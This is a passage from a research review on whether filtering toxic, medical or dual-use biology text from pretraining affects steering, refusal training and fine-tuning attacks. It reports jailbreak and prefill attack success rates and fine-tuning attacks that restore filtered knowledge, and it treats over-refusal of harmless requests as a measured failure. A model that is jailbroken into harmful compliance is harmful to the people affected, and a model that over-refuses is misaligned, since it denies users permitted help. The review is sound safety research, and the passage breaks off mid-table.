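On ToxiGen, the 10% model is at least 12 points ahead throughout. On RealToxicityPrompts, it leads by nearly 4 points under light steering, but the lead shrinks as the steering gets stronger, and the model is slightly behind at a loss of 2.88. The last two differences are too small to interpret, because with 3,000 prompts the standard error of a difference at this level could be as large as 0.9 points, not counting variation between training runs.

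Straight-line interpolation probably makes the 10% model look slightly better than it should in the rows where the clean model's values are estimates. Toxicity falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the loss rises, so the clean model's true curve should run slightly below the line. If its loss rises with the square of the steering strength between the two settings, its RealToxicityPrompts score at a loss of 2.85 would be about 14.5 instead of 14.7. Its ToxiGen score would be about 21.2, so the gap there would still be large.

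Loss on web text is also only one measure of damage. *GAPS* (2026), which introduces a more selective form of steering, compares methods on RealToxicityPrompts at matched levels of toxicity, using both perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and MMLU scores. On Gemma-3 (4B), the new method preserved much more of the MMLU score than other methods did. On Qwen-3 (1.7B), the methods did about equally well on MMLU over most of the range. Li and colleagues reported MMLU only for their unsteered models, so the 10% model and the clean model could still lose different abilities at the same loss.

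### Which texts the directions came from

The contrast between the two tests might arise because the steering directions were probably fitted to ToxiGen, which is also one of the tests. Li and colleagues don't state, in the main text or the appendix, which texts they used to fit the directions. But the method needs a probe for every head, and the only such probes they describe were fitted to ToxiGen. They used another set of toxic comments only to probe whole layers for their word lists. They also mention no step to keep the fitted texts out of the test prompts. Li, Patel and colleagues took this precaution with TruthfulQA by splitting the questions in two and testing each half with directions from the other.

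Overlap alone wouldn't favour either model, because both would benefit from it, but it could widen the gap if the 10% model learned more from the ToxiGen texts. 4chan posters often attack the same groups as ToxiGen's toxic texts, so a model trained on their posts might have a well-developed direction for abuse of minorities in particular. Such a direction would suit ToxiGen better than RealToxicityPrompts.

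*Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) suggests that the choice of texts used to build a steering vector can have a large effect on how well it controls refusals. Bodin and colleagues built seven vectors from seven datasets, each with 128 requests followed by refusals and 128 followed by compliant answers. They applied the vectors at the same layer of the same models and measured the share of prompts on which at least one steering strength turned a refusal into an answer, or an answer into a refusal. Depending on the dataset, this share ranged from 73% to 99% on Tülu-3-8B, an open model whose fine-tuning data are public, and from 67% to 96% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

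Bodin and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that a model's own fine-tuning data give stronger vectors than outside data. The best vector came from Tülu's own data, but an outside dataset scored 97.7% and beat the other two datasets Tülu had trained on. The seven datasets also ranked similarly on Llama, which as far as anyone knows had trained on none of them. It is safer to conclude that some datasets give much better vectors than others, for reasons that may have little to do with the model.

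A more favourable reading of Li and colleagues' result is that the ToxiGen gap is real and 4chan text helps a developer suppress the kind of abuse that 4chan contains. Fitting both models' directions on a third dataset and repeating both tests could separate the two explanations. If the ToxiGen gap then shrank to the size of the RealToxicityPrompts gap, overlap would be the better explanation. For now, RealToxicityPrompts is the fairer test. Li and colleagues also used the ToxiGen results to pick the 10% mixture as the best of six, which would somewhat exaggerate its advantage on that test.

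### Jailbreak attempts

Li and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak attack, which uses access to a model's weights to search for prompts that make it comply with harmful requests. They tried it on 200 requests against both models, with and without strong steering:

| | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% |

Steering clearly made the attack less successful against both models. With steering, the attack succeeded on 92 requests against the clean model and 77 against the 10% model. This 7.5-point difference is within sampling error. If the two sets of outcomes were independent, its standard error would be about 4.9 points, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 17 points.

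Li and colleagues probably gave both models the same 200 requests, which would allow a more sensitive test that uses only the requests where the outcomes differed. By the usual approximation, the gap would be significant at the 5% level if the outcomes differed on no more than 57 requests. Li and colleagues published only the totals, so nobody else can check how many differed.

Even a significant gap would be hard to interpret, because the comparison steers both models at equal strength but leaves them with different losses. Strong steering left the 10% model with a loss of 3.23 and the clean model with 2.88. A badly damaged model may fail to give a harmful answer because it can't give a coherent one. To match the clean model's loss, the 10% model would have needed a strength only slightly above medium, and Li and colleagues did not report the attack's success at that strength.

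### Can one setting be fair to two models?

Work on other models and concepts suggests that fixed steering strengths are a poor basis for comparison. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small chat models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or adopting a caring tone. They used 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths, and an automated judge sorted 1.4 million outputs by whether they lacked the concept, expressed it in a coherent answer, or were incoherent. As the strength increased, the share of coherent answers expressing the concept rose and then fell. Some concepts had a wide range of workable strengths, while others went from no effect to incoherence with a small increase. The prompt also affected the results, but less than the concept did.

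The workable strengths also differed between models. For directions taken from probes, they were more than 20 times smaller on LLaMA-3.2-3B than on the other two. Inference-time intervention should reduce this variation because it measures strength in standard deviations, but the losses of the clean and 10% models show that some remains. Fan and colleagues found overall success rates of only 11 to 23%, depending on the model and method. Those averages include many strengths far too low or too high, so they understate the success rate a developer could achieve by tuning the strength.

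*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on Qwen-2.5-7B. Stronger steering generally made the target concept more prominent, but past a certain point the model followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. A combined score therefore peaked at moderate strengths.

This affects how to read the rise in steered toxicity beyond 10% 4chan text. Li and colleagues call 10% a sweet spot for models of this size and suggest that too much toxic text can make a model less steerable. But they compared all six mixtures at the same three steering strengths and published the steered losses for only two. The models with 15 to 25% 4chan text might have needed a different strength or number of heads. Without their losses, it is impossible to tell whether they were harder to steer or the settings suited them less well.

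Where steering is applied can matter as much as how strong it is. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the layers where steering works depend heavily on the concept, so a test at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when it would work well at another. Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by selecting heads from the whole network. However, they selected heads by probe accuracy, and an accurate probe may use activations that have little effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested this by restricting probes to directions that strongly influence the model's later computation. The restricted probes detected concepts nearly as well, and steering with them improved by a median of 17% on a Llama model and 118% on a Gemma model. The 30 heads with the best probes are therefore not necessarily the best 30 to steer, and the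 mismatch could be larger in one of the two models.

Average scores can also hide failures on individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied in size from sample to sample and was unreliable for many of the behaviours. Braun also cites earlier studies in which steering was counterproductive on some samples. Li and colleagues report only average toxicity, so steering may have made some outputs more toxic even where the average fell. A developer who cares about the worst outputs would want to know whether this happened more often in the clean model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the prompt template and the source dataset can also change the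 result.

The length of training may also matter. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) took checkpoints of the model CrystalCoder at regular intervals during pretraining, lightly fine-tuned each one on dialogue, and tried to steer it towards six emotions. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could already express anger on request before that point. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and gave weaker results. These experiments used the same steering strength at every checkpoint, so some of the apparent jump could reflect a setting that suited the later checkpoints better.

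If steerability does develop late in training, that could explain part of the advantage from 4chan text, because the 10% model trained on about 11% more text in total than the clean model. Both models also trained on far less text than O'Brien and colleagues' models. With longer training, a model with little toxic text in its corpus might still develop a usable toxicity direction from the mild or quoted abuse that gets past a filter. Nobody has steered a filtered model and an unfiltered one at several points in training to see whether the gap closes.

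## Do detoxification and refusal training work as well on a filtered model?

Unlike steering, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and most developers use it to make models avoid abuse or decline certain requests. Whether filtering interferes with this training seems to depend on the training method and on what the filter removed. One detoxification method worked much better on models trained with some 4chan text, while another worked about equally well with or without it. Refusal training on medical questions worked best on a model that had never processed the words its filter flagged as medical.

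### How the training works

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token, as in pretraining. The data contains no bad answers, so the model can learn what to avoid only indirectly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. The loss for one pair is

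−log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. At the start the two are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Unlike SFT, DPO can therefore push the model away from a specific bad answer.

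Refusal training can use either method. Developers usually include ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers so that the model also learns when not to refuse.

### Why the outcome needs two numbers

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on a test of harmful requests. A fair test therefore measures both the unwanted behaviour that remains and over-refusal. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) does this for 21 open-weight models, using the share of toxic prompts that draw unsafe output and the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

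On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B produced unsafe output for 0.30% of toxic prompts but refused 11.12% of harmless ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but produced unsafe output for 29.71% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures (0.16% and 0.80%), and Airavata-7B did badly on both (11.70% and 40.70%). Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its vulnerability, but 21 models are too few to support that claim. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate correlation in either direction is possible. The four examples are enough, however, to show that measuring one rate is not a substitute for measuring the other.

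Refusal training can cause over-refusal. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a model learns to react to whatever cues the refused training requests share, including harmless ones. A filtered model may have little besides these cues to tell it which requests to refuse, which fits Lee and colleagues' expectation that it will over-refuse.

For detoxification, the second number is again the model's loss on ordinary text.

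### Detoxification

Li and colleagues applied SFT and DPO to their Olmo-1B models and measured toxicity and loss as they had for steering:

| 4chan share | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RealToxicityPrompts | SFT: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
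| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

After SFT, the share of 4chan text has little effect on toxicity. ToxiGen toxicity falls by 1.8 points, from 39.27 with 0% 4chan text to 37.45 with 15%. With 3,000 prompts, the standard error of that difference could be as large as 1.3 points. Every mixture scores slightly below the clean model on both tests, so the effect may be real, but it is small.

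After DPO, the difference is large. ToxiGen toxicity falls from 38.86 to 26.88 over the same range, and toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts falls by more than half. As with steering, the benefit shrinks when the share of 4chan text is too high.

The DPO results are better evidence for Li and colleagues' view than their steering results. DPO did almost the same damage to the rest of the output of the clean model and the model with 10% 4chan text, raising the loss by 0.11 for each, whereas strong steering damaged the 10% model much more. The gap also appears on both tests, and it is wider on RealToxicityPrompts (about 17 points) than on ToxiGen (about 11). Under steering, the 10% model had a clear lead only on ToxiGen, which probably also supplied the steering directions. DPO did not use ToxiGen, so that overlap can't explain the gap after DPO.

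Li and colleagues describe toxicity as easier to remove from models trained on toxic data, and this is true even for SFT if we measure the drop in toxicity. SFT lowered the 10% model's ToxiGen score by about 12 points and the clean model's by only 2. But the 10% model started out 8 points more toxic, and the two finished less than 2 points apart. Developers care about the final level, and by that measure SFT mostly offset the toxicity that the 4chan text had added to the 10% model.

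### Why the training method matters

Neither method used data designed to reduce toxicity. The SFT data were general instruction sets, including web questions and code, and the DPO data came from UltraFeedback, a general set of rated answers. The experiment therefore measures a side effect of ordinary post-training. A developer who wanted a less toxic model would use examples chosen for that purpose, which might narrow or widen the gap between the clean model and the others.

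The methods may give different results because only DPO uses rejected answers. SFT trains every model to imitate the same sample answers, which could bring them all to a similar level of toxicity whatever they learned before. In DPO, some rejected answers are presumably ruder than the preferred ones. A model that already represents toxicity clearly could learn from a few such pairs to avoid abuse in general, while a model with a less distinct representation might learn only to avoid those particular answers. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' theory, but they did not test it, for example by repeating the training without the pairs that differ in toxicity.

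A later paper, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), also found that models that behave alike after SFT can differ after DPO. The experiment started from a partly trained OLMo-2-1B model and continued pretraining six copies, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. All six then went through the same SFT, which included some refusals, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback. After SFT, the copy further pretrained on ordinary web text and the one further pretrained on safety text refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web copy and 24.0 points for the safety copy, averaged over three random seeds.

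This supports the idea that pretraining data can affect how a model responds to DPO even when it behaves normally after SFT. However, the safety text was quite unlike raw 4chan posts, since it included criticism or revisions of the harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers it contained. The protection also depended on the safety text coming at the very end of pretraining. The effect ranged from 3.3 points on one set of plainly harmful requests to 16.2 points on a set designed to resemble harmless ones.

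Training on the same preference data made Li and colleagues' models less toxic but made these models much less likely to refuse. Success at detoxification is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will keep its refusals, so developers need to measure both.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, provide some evidence that a developer can suppress toxicity without the model first learning it. They estimated which training tokens contributed most to toxic output and changed the pretraining loss to penalise the model for predicting them, applying the penalty to at most 2% of tokens. Models that received both this penalty and existing alignment methods were 10 to 30 times less toxic than models that received neither. They also report that the models trained with the penalty had no toxic direction in their activations, so the alignment methods apparently helped without one.

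Coalson and colleagues penalize toxic text during pretraining rather than filtering it out. The penalty trains the model to treat such text as unlikely, much as DPO does with rejected answers, while filtering gives the model no training signal about it. When they instead removed the training examples that a standard version of their estimate ranked as most harmful, up to a tenth of the data, toxicity fell by no more than 10%. They also trained their models on a sample of only one billion tokens, repeated four times. Their results with the penalty show that suppressing toxicity in both pretraining and post-training can work well, but not that post-training would be equally effective if toxic text were deleted.

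### Refusing medical questions

Rathi and Radford tested refusal training on the chat versions of their 1.8-billion-parameter models. They fine-tuned each model to give one-sentence refusals to questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of medical questions that people commonly type into search engines, while answering requests from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, normally. They chose Alpaca partly because its sentences are built like those in HealthSearchQA, and they removed its medical questions. They then tested the models on unseen questions from both sets, using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each answer was a refusal. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

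| Pretraining | Refusals on health questions | Refusals on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the baseline's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than on other requests | Almost as often as on health questions |

Token removal gave the best result on both measures. Document filtering failed on the second because the model had not learned which requests to refuse. Rathi and Radford would have missed this failure if they had tested only health questions.

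The model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the baseline, so the baseline must have refused at most about half of the health questions, although every health question in its training had a refusal as the answer. The training was evidently quite light. Rathi and Radford reused the settings from chat training, including a low learning rate, rather than looking for the best settings for each model. With more training, the baseline might also refuse nearly every health question. The experiment shows that the filtered model learned to refuse more readily, but not that it would keep this advantage if both models had thorough training.

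Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words. This fits the ranking of the two token filters, because a word like "catheter" would be almost entirely new to the model trained with token removal, while the model trained with loss masking had read it many times as context.

The explanation may extend to document filtering. Stray medical words survive a document filter, so they are neither new nor fully familiar to the model. The model also learned less medicine than the baseline, which makes the subject harder to recognise. This would explain why it failed to separate the two sets of questions, but Rathi and Radford did not test it, and one of their results suggests that something else is involved. In a second version of the experiment, they trained the models to refuse with a special token instead of a sentence. The model with document filtering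 rarely refused Alpaca requests in this version and fell only slightly behind the baseline on health questions. Token removal still did substantially better than the baseline, and loss masking did about as well. Part of the over-refusal in the first version therefore came from the form of the refusal. A refusal in prose starts with common words, which may spread more easily to other answers than a token with no other use.

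A model that detects only unfamiliar words may struggle to tell one filtered topic from another, as the probes on neurology and infectious disease suggested. Rathi and Radford's test did not require the model to tell topics apart, because the correct response to every health question was a refusal. But a developer who filters out dangerous virology would probably still want the model to answer a nurse's question about vaccines. The over-refusal test was also easy, since Rathi and Radford had removed the medical requests from Alpaca. A model that reacts to unfamiliar words would be most likely to refuse by mistake on questions just outside the filtered subject, such as a farmer asking about a sick cow or a student asking how cells divide. Rathi and Radford did not report refusals on such questions.

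The refusal rate also understates the benefit of filtering when a model fails to refuse. Before refusal training, answers to health questions from models trained with token filtering scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the baseline's. A nonsensical answer does less damage than a correct one if the aim is to stop the model from giving useful medical instructions, but more if the aim is to protect users who might believe it.

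### Training only on safe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, studied refusals across a wider range of harmful requests. They scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections and rewritings of it. They then gave every model the same kind of instruction tuning, which included refusals, and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured the rate again. This tests whether refusals survive the kind of harmless further training that developers and their customers often need.

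Before any instruction tuning, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the model with the full set of pretraining changes. After safety tuning, the rate was near zero for all the models. After the mathematics training, it rose to 38.8% for the standard model and about 8% for the best version. But Maini and colleagues also write that the mathematics training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which would put it at about 10% beforehand, so the near-zero figure for that model is uncertain.

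They also measured how much each change to the data contributed, using the rate after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| With moral education texts | 20.0% |
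| With warning markers and a safer decoding method | About 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text complied more often than the unfiltered one. Maini and colleagues argue that it had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. But the increase is only 5 points. On a thousand test requests, sampling error alone would be about 2 points, and another training run could shift the result further. We can reasonably conclude that strict filtering did not make refusals last longer, but we can be less sure that it made them weaker.

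The filter was also much stricter than most developers would use. It kept only text with a score of 0, so it dropped mildly sensitive pages along with the worst ones. In the rewriting step, another language model turned pages scored 1 to 3 into explanations that kept the facts and added context. For example, a web page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. According to Maini and colleagues, rewriting could not cover the pages scored 4 or 5, so the model with a rate of 33.6% seems to have trained without them. If so, leaving out the most harmful pages and rewriting the milder ones worked better than leaving everything in.

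The later steps provide less evidence about filtering, because they add examples of the desired behaviour. The refusal dialogues and moral education texts, a form of refusal training that starts during pretraining, lowered the rate by a further 13.6 points. That is much more than the difference between training on filtered and unfiltered text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than filtering out discussion of misaligned ones. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) later varied the timing of Maini and colleagues' changes.

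The last step keeps harmful text in the corpus and labels it. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random places in unsafe passages. During generation, their decoding method tracks several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to produce the marker next, and chooses among the rest. The developer can therefore use what the model has learned about harmful text. When Maini and colleagues introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times as high as when they introduced it during pretraining. But a developer can enforce the decoding method only on its own servers, because anyone with the weights can generate text without it.

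Filtering sometimes works better than rewriting. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a set of drugs and their effects, and wrote text about them in which the only harmful content named a drug for causing a given injury. They pretrained small models on different versions of this text, including a filtered one and a rewritten one, and then taught the models to refuse harmful questions. All the models refused direct requests. When an attacker supplied the first word or marker of the answer, the filtered model gave harmful information 30.6% of the time, and the model trained on rewritten text did so 43.0% of the time. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the rates were 43.2% and 62.0%.

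The filtered model could still answer because its corpus included which drugs had which side effects, and it learned to reverse those facts. Removing the side effects as well brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% in the unfiltered model to 53.9%. Rewriting may have done worse here because the rewritten text still contained the harmful fact, with a warning attached. Many harmful requests in Maini and colleagues' tests concern conduct, such as harassment or fraud, where a model may learn something useful from context without gaining a new capability.

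Maini and colleagues' evidence on over-refusal is weaker than their evidence on attacks. They tested the models on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful and found that safety pretraining didn't increase over-refusal. However, their introduction mentions a modest increase, and *Beyond Safe Data* later found severe over-refusal in the model Maini and colleagues released. That model combines all of their changes, including the refusal dialogues, so its over-refusal can't be attributed to filtering. For the model trained only on the safest text, they discuss the attack success rate but not how often it refused harmless requests.

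## How much fine-tuning data restores a filtered capability?

Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals, so for a published model, the amount of training needed to restore a filtered capability also matters. Published estimates range from about 100,000 tokens to more than 305 million. Restoring a capability usually takes more training in filtered models than in models that learned it and then went through unlearning. However, filtering's advantage depends heavily on the test, and in one recent experiment it shrank or reversed even though the models' outputs did not change.

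### Two definitions of recovery cost

Recovery cost can be either the number of tokens needed to reach the unfiltered baseline's loss or the gap in accuracy that remains after a fixed budget of B tokens:

G(B) = A₀ − A(B).

Here A₀ is the baseline's accuracy on questions about the target content, and A(B) is the filtered model's accuracy after the attack. A positive gap means matching the baseline takes more than B tokens, but it doesn't show how many more.

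The amount of data needed can depend on whether recovery is measured by loss or accuracy. Most tokens in a medical article are ordinary words or stock phrases, so a model can lower its loss a lot by learning how such articles are written. Accuracy on factual questions depends more on knowing particular facts, but it is a coarser measure. Small models often score close to chance, and the standard error on a test of 868 questions is about 1.7 percentage points.

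The amount of fine-tuning data that restores a capability in an experiment is only an upper limit on what a skilled attacker would need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that different attacks could probably recover more capability from their models than their own attacks did.

### Reviving and teaching

Fine-tuning on target content can raise a model's score by reviving knowledge that was still in the weights or by teaching that knowledge afresh. Only revival shows that a safeguard failed to remove the knowledge, because any model will learn facts from enough text that contains them.

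In a 2024 paper on whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights, Deeb and Roger proposed a way to tell whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge the model still has or teaches it again. They fine-tuned the model on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove and tested it on others. For example, the facts might be the dates of 200 obscure battles, none of which helps in guessing another. An attacker trains the model on 100 of the dates and then asks for the rest. If the model gives the other 100 correctly, they must have been in its weights already. If it gives only the dates it was trained on correctly, the attacker taught them.

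In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), Chen, Hsieh and colleagues show how much the two can differ. They took small Llama models that had learned facts about invented authors and used RMU and other methods to make them forget some of those facts. They then fine-tuned each model for one pass on the facts it was meant to keep, the facts it was meant to forget, or both. They did the same with a reference model that had never learned the facts the others were meant to forget. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how much of a forgotten answer the 1-billion-parameter model can finish word for word.

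| | Before fine-tuning | After kept facts | After forgotten facts | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Never learned the facts | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |

Training on the kept facts quadrupled the RMU model's score even though those facts contained none of the forgotten answers, so the training must have revived knowledge the model still had. The reference model's score hardly changed even when the training data contained the answers, because one pass was too short to teach them. If the filter worked well, a filtered model should behave like the reference model.

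The same table shows how much the choice of attack data matters. Fine-tuning on both sets together restored far more of the capability than either set alone. The gap was even larger on the 3-billion-parameter model, where the figures were 0.123 and 0.139 for the separate sets and 0.755 for both. Someone who tested only one of the separate sets would have thought that RMU worked fairly well on that model. Chen and colleagues used one learning rate and one pass throughout, so a differently tuned attack could change these numbers.

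Training on harmless data also restored knowledge that a model had acquired in ordinary pretraining. On a 14-billion-parameter model, RMU lowered accuracy on questions about offensive cybersecurity from 58.3% to 47.9%. Training for one pass over data from outside the forget domain raised it to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss.

### A fixed budget of dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues attacked filtered models by training each one for two passes over the biology papers that had also supplied their filter's key terms. This took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about half of them repeats. The ten earlier papers they list on comparable attacks used at most 3,000 steps. They ran the attack four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training only a small set of added ones.

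O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. Many of the questions can be answered correctly without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other language models all got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right when shown only the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 and kept the other 868 for their multiple-choice test. They also built a cloze test, which shows the model the question with one answer at a time. The model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability after a correction for length.

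Even before the attack, filtering had a larger effect on the cloze test than on the multiple-choice test. On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered baseline scored 43.0% and the model with the stronger filter scored 35.4%, so filtering removed less than half of the baseline's lead over guessing. On the cloze test, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%, so filtering removed the whole lead. The cloze test is probably the better measure of whether a model knows the facts, because a model that can compare the options may be able to rule some out using general biology or their phrasing.

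After the full attack, the filtered models still scored below the baseline, even though some WMDP-Bio questions came from papers in the attack data. By Deeb and Roger's standard, this design favours the attacker, because fine-tuning could raise the score by teaching the model new knowledge as well as by reviving knowledge it already had.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains small added components so that the model's activations on harmful text point at right angles to their original direction, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. A second version also trains the model to resist changes to its activations that are designed to elicit the harmful behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on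 the cloze test. However, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the circuit-broken ones. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model may have made the capability slightly harder to restore, but no combination of the two methods withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also contained relevant documents.

O'Brien and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is the paper's clearest evidence that filtering prevented the knowledge from forming, because fine-tuning on WikiText could restore suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology but could hardly teach it to a model that lacked it.

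They also tested whether the filtered models were simply unused to exam questions, by training the baseline and the model with the weaker filter on about 36 million tokens of multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both gained 2 points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. If the filtered model had known the answers but not how to respond to the format, it should have gained more than the baseline.

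A rising score doesn't prove that a model has learned the facts. O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of false claims about dangerous biology to the last phase of pretraining, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. The documents slightly slowed the attack on the multiple-choice test, but often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents can't teach correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. Genuine papers could have the same effect, so some of the recovery in an attack like theirs may also come from better guessing.

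Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens takes little compute. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, compared with more than 15,000 processor-hours to pretrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be harder, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous text would take more expertise to assemble. They did not measure how the quality of such data affects the attack.

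### Reaching the baseline's loss

Three other studies counted the tokens needed to reach the baseline's loss. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their medical models on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the one with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with token removal needed 13 times as many.

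Before the fine-tuning attack, the RMU model's loss on medical text was about three times that of the model with token removal, but it fell steeply within a few steps. The filtered models' losses fell more gradually. A model's initial loss on the target text is therefore a poor guide to how long the capability will take to restore.

Comparing the two kinds of filter also supports this. Before fine-tuning, the model with token removal was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token removal therefore had more than 200 times the effect by this measure, but recovery took only about 9 times as much fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining with every method, and that this proportion fell fastest with RMU.

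Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a wider gap between RMU and document filtering. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep it from learning biology. Restoring the baseline's loss on biology took 13 million tokens after RMU and 85 million after a filter that removed only biology articles. A stricter filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment raised the number only to 92 million, so leaving those articles in apparently gave the attacker little help.

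Restoring the capability took the same 92 million tokens with their own method, which doesn't discard the biology articles. It reserves a few parts of the network for the target subject, lets the biology articles update only those parts, and sets them to zero after training. The method is meant to cope with labelling mistakes, because when the classifier misses target text, much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the parts that are set to zero. It needed 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

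Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses the documents removed by filtering as negative examples. It trains a model on the filtered corpus, but after every 50 steps it takes one step that raises the loss on the most medical of the removed documents. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the baseline's loss on PubMed took 0.10 million fine-tuning tokens after document filtering alone and 2.09 million after DETER, about 20 times as many.

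Suppression's advantage over document filtering grew with model size. From 113 million to 1 billion parameters, the fine-tuning data needed to undo suppression rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million tokens, while the data needed to undo filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.10 million. But the largest model was also pretrained on about nine times as many tokens as the smallest. As a share of pretraining tokens, the data needed to undo suppression stayed between 0.010% and 0.017%, with no upward trend, and the data needed to undo filtering fell about twelvefold. Glarou and Jaggi also used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model, so the results are not perfectly comparable across sizes.

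The results also depend on how medical ability is measured. By the PubMed measure, which reflects fluency in medical prose, suppression took nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as token removal at the largest model size. But Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much probability the models gave to correct answers on medical exams. When they continued the attack to 0.08% of pretraining, the suppressed model ended up no worse on this measure than the model with token removal. Suppression also had a drawback before the attack: the suppressed model did somewhat worse than the model with document filtering on exam questions about biology and general subjects.

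Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that they had already filtered. Restoring the capability took 0.15 million fine-tuning tokens with RMU and 0.10 million without it, so adding RMU to document filtering increased the data needed by about half. This doesn't show that RMU outperforms filtering, because the experiment didn't compare the two as alternatives, as Rathi and Radford did.

### Why the figures differ so much

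The table below compares the results. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 pretraining tokens per parameter. The shares marked with an asterisk are based on the assumption that Shilov and colleagues trained their model at the same ratio.

| Study and method | Model size | Threshold | Attack data | Tokens to reach it | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
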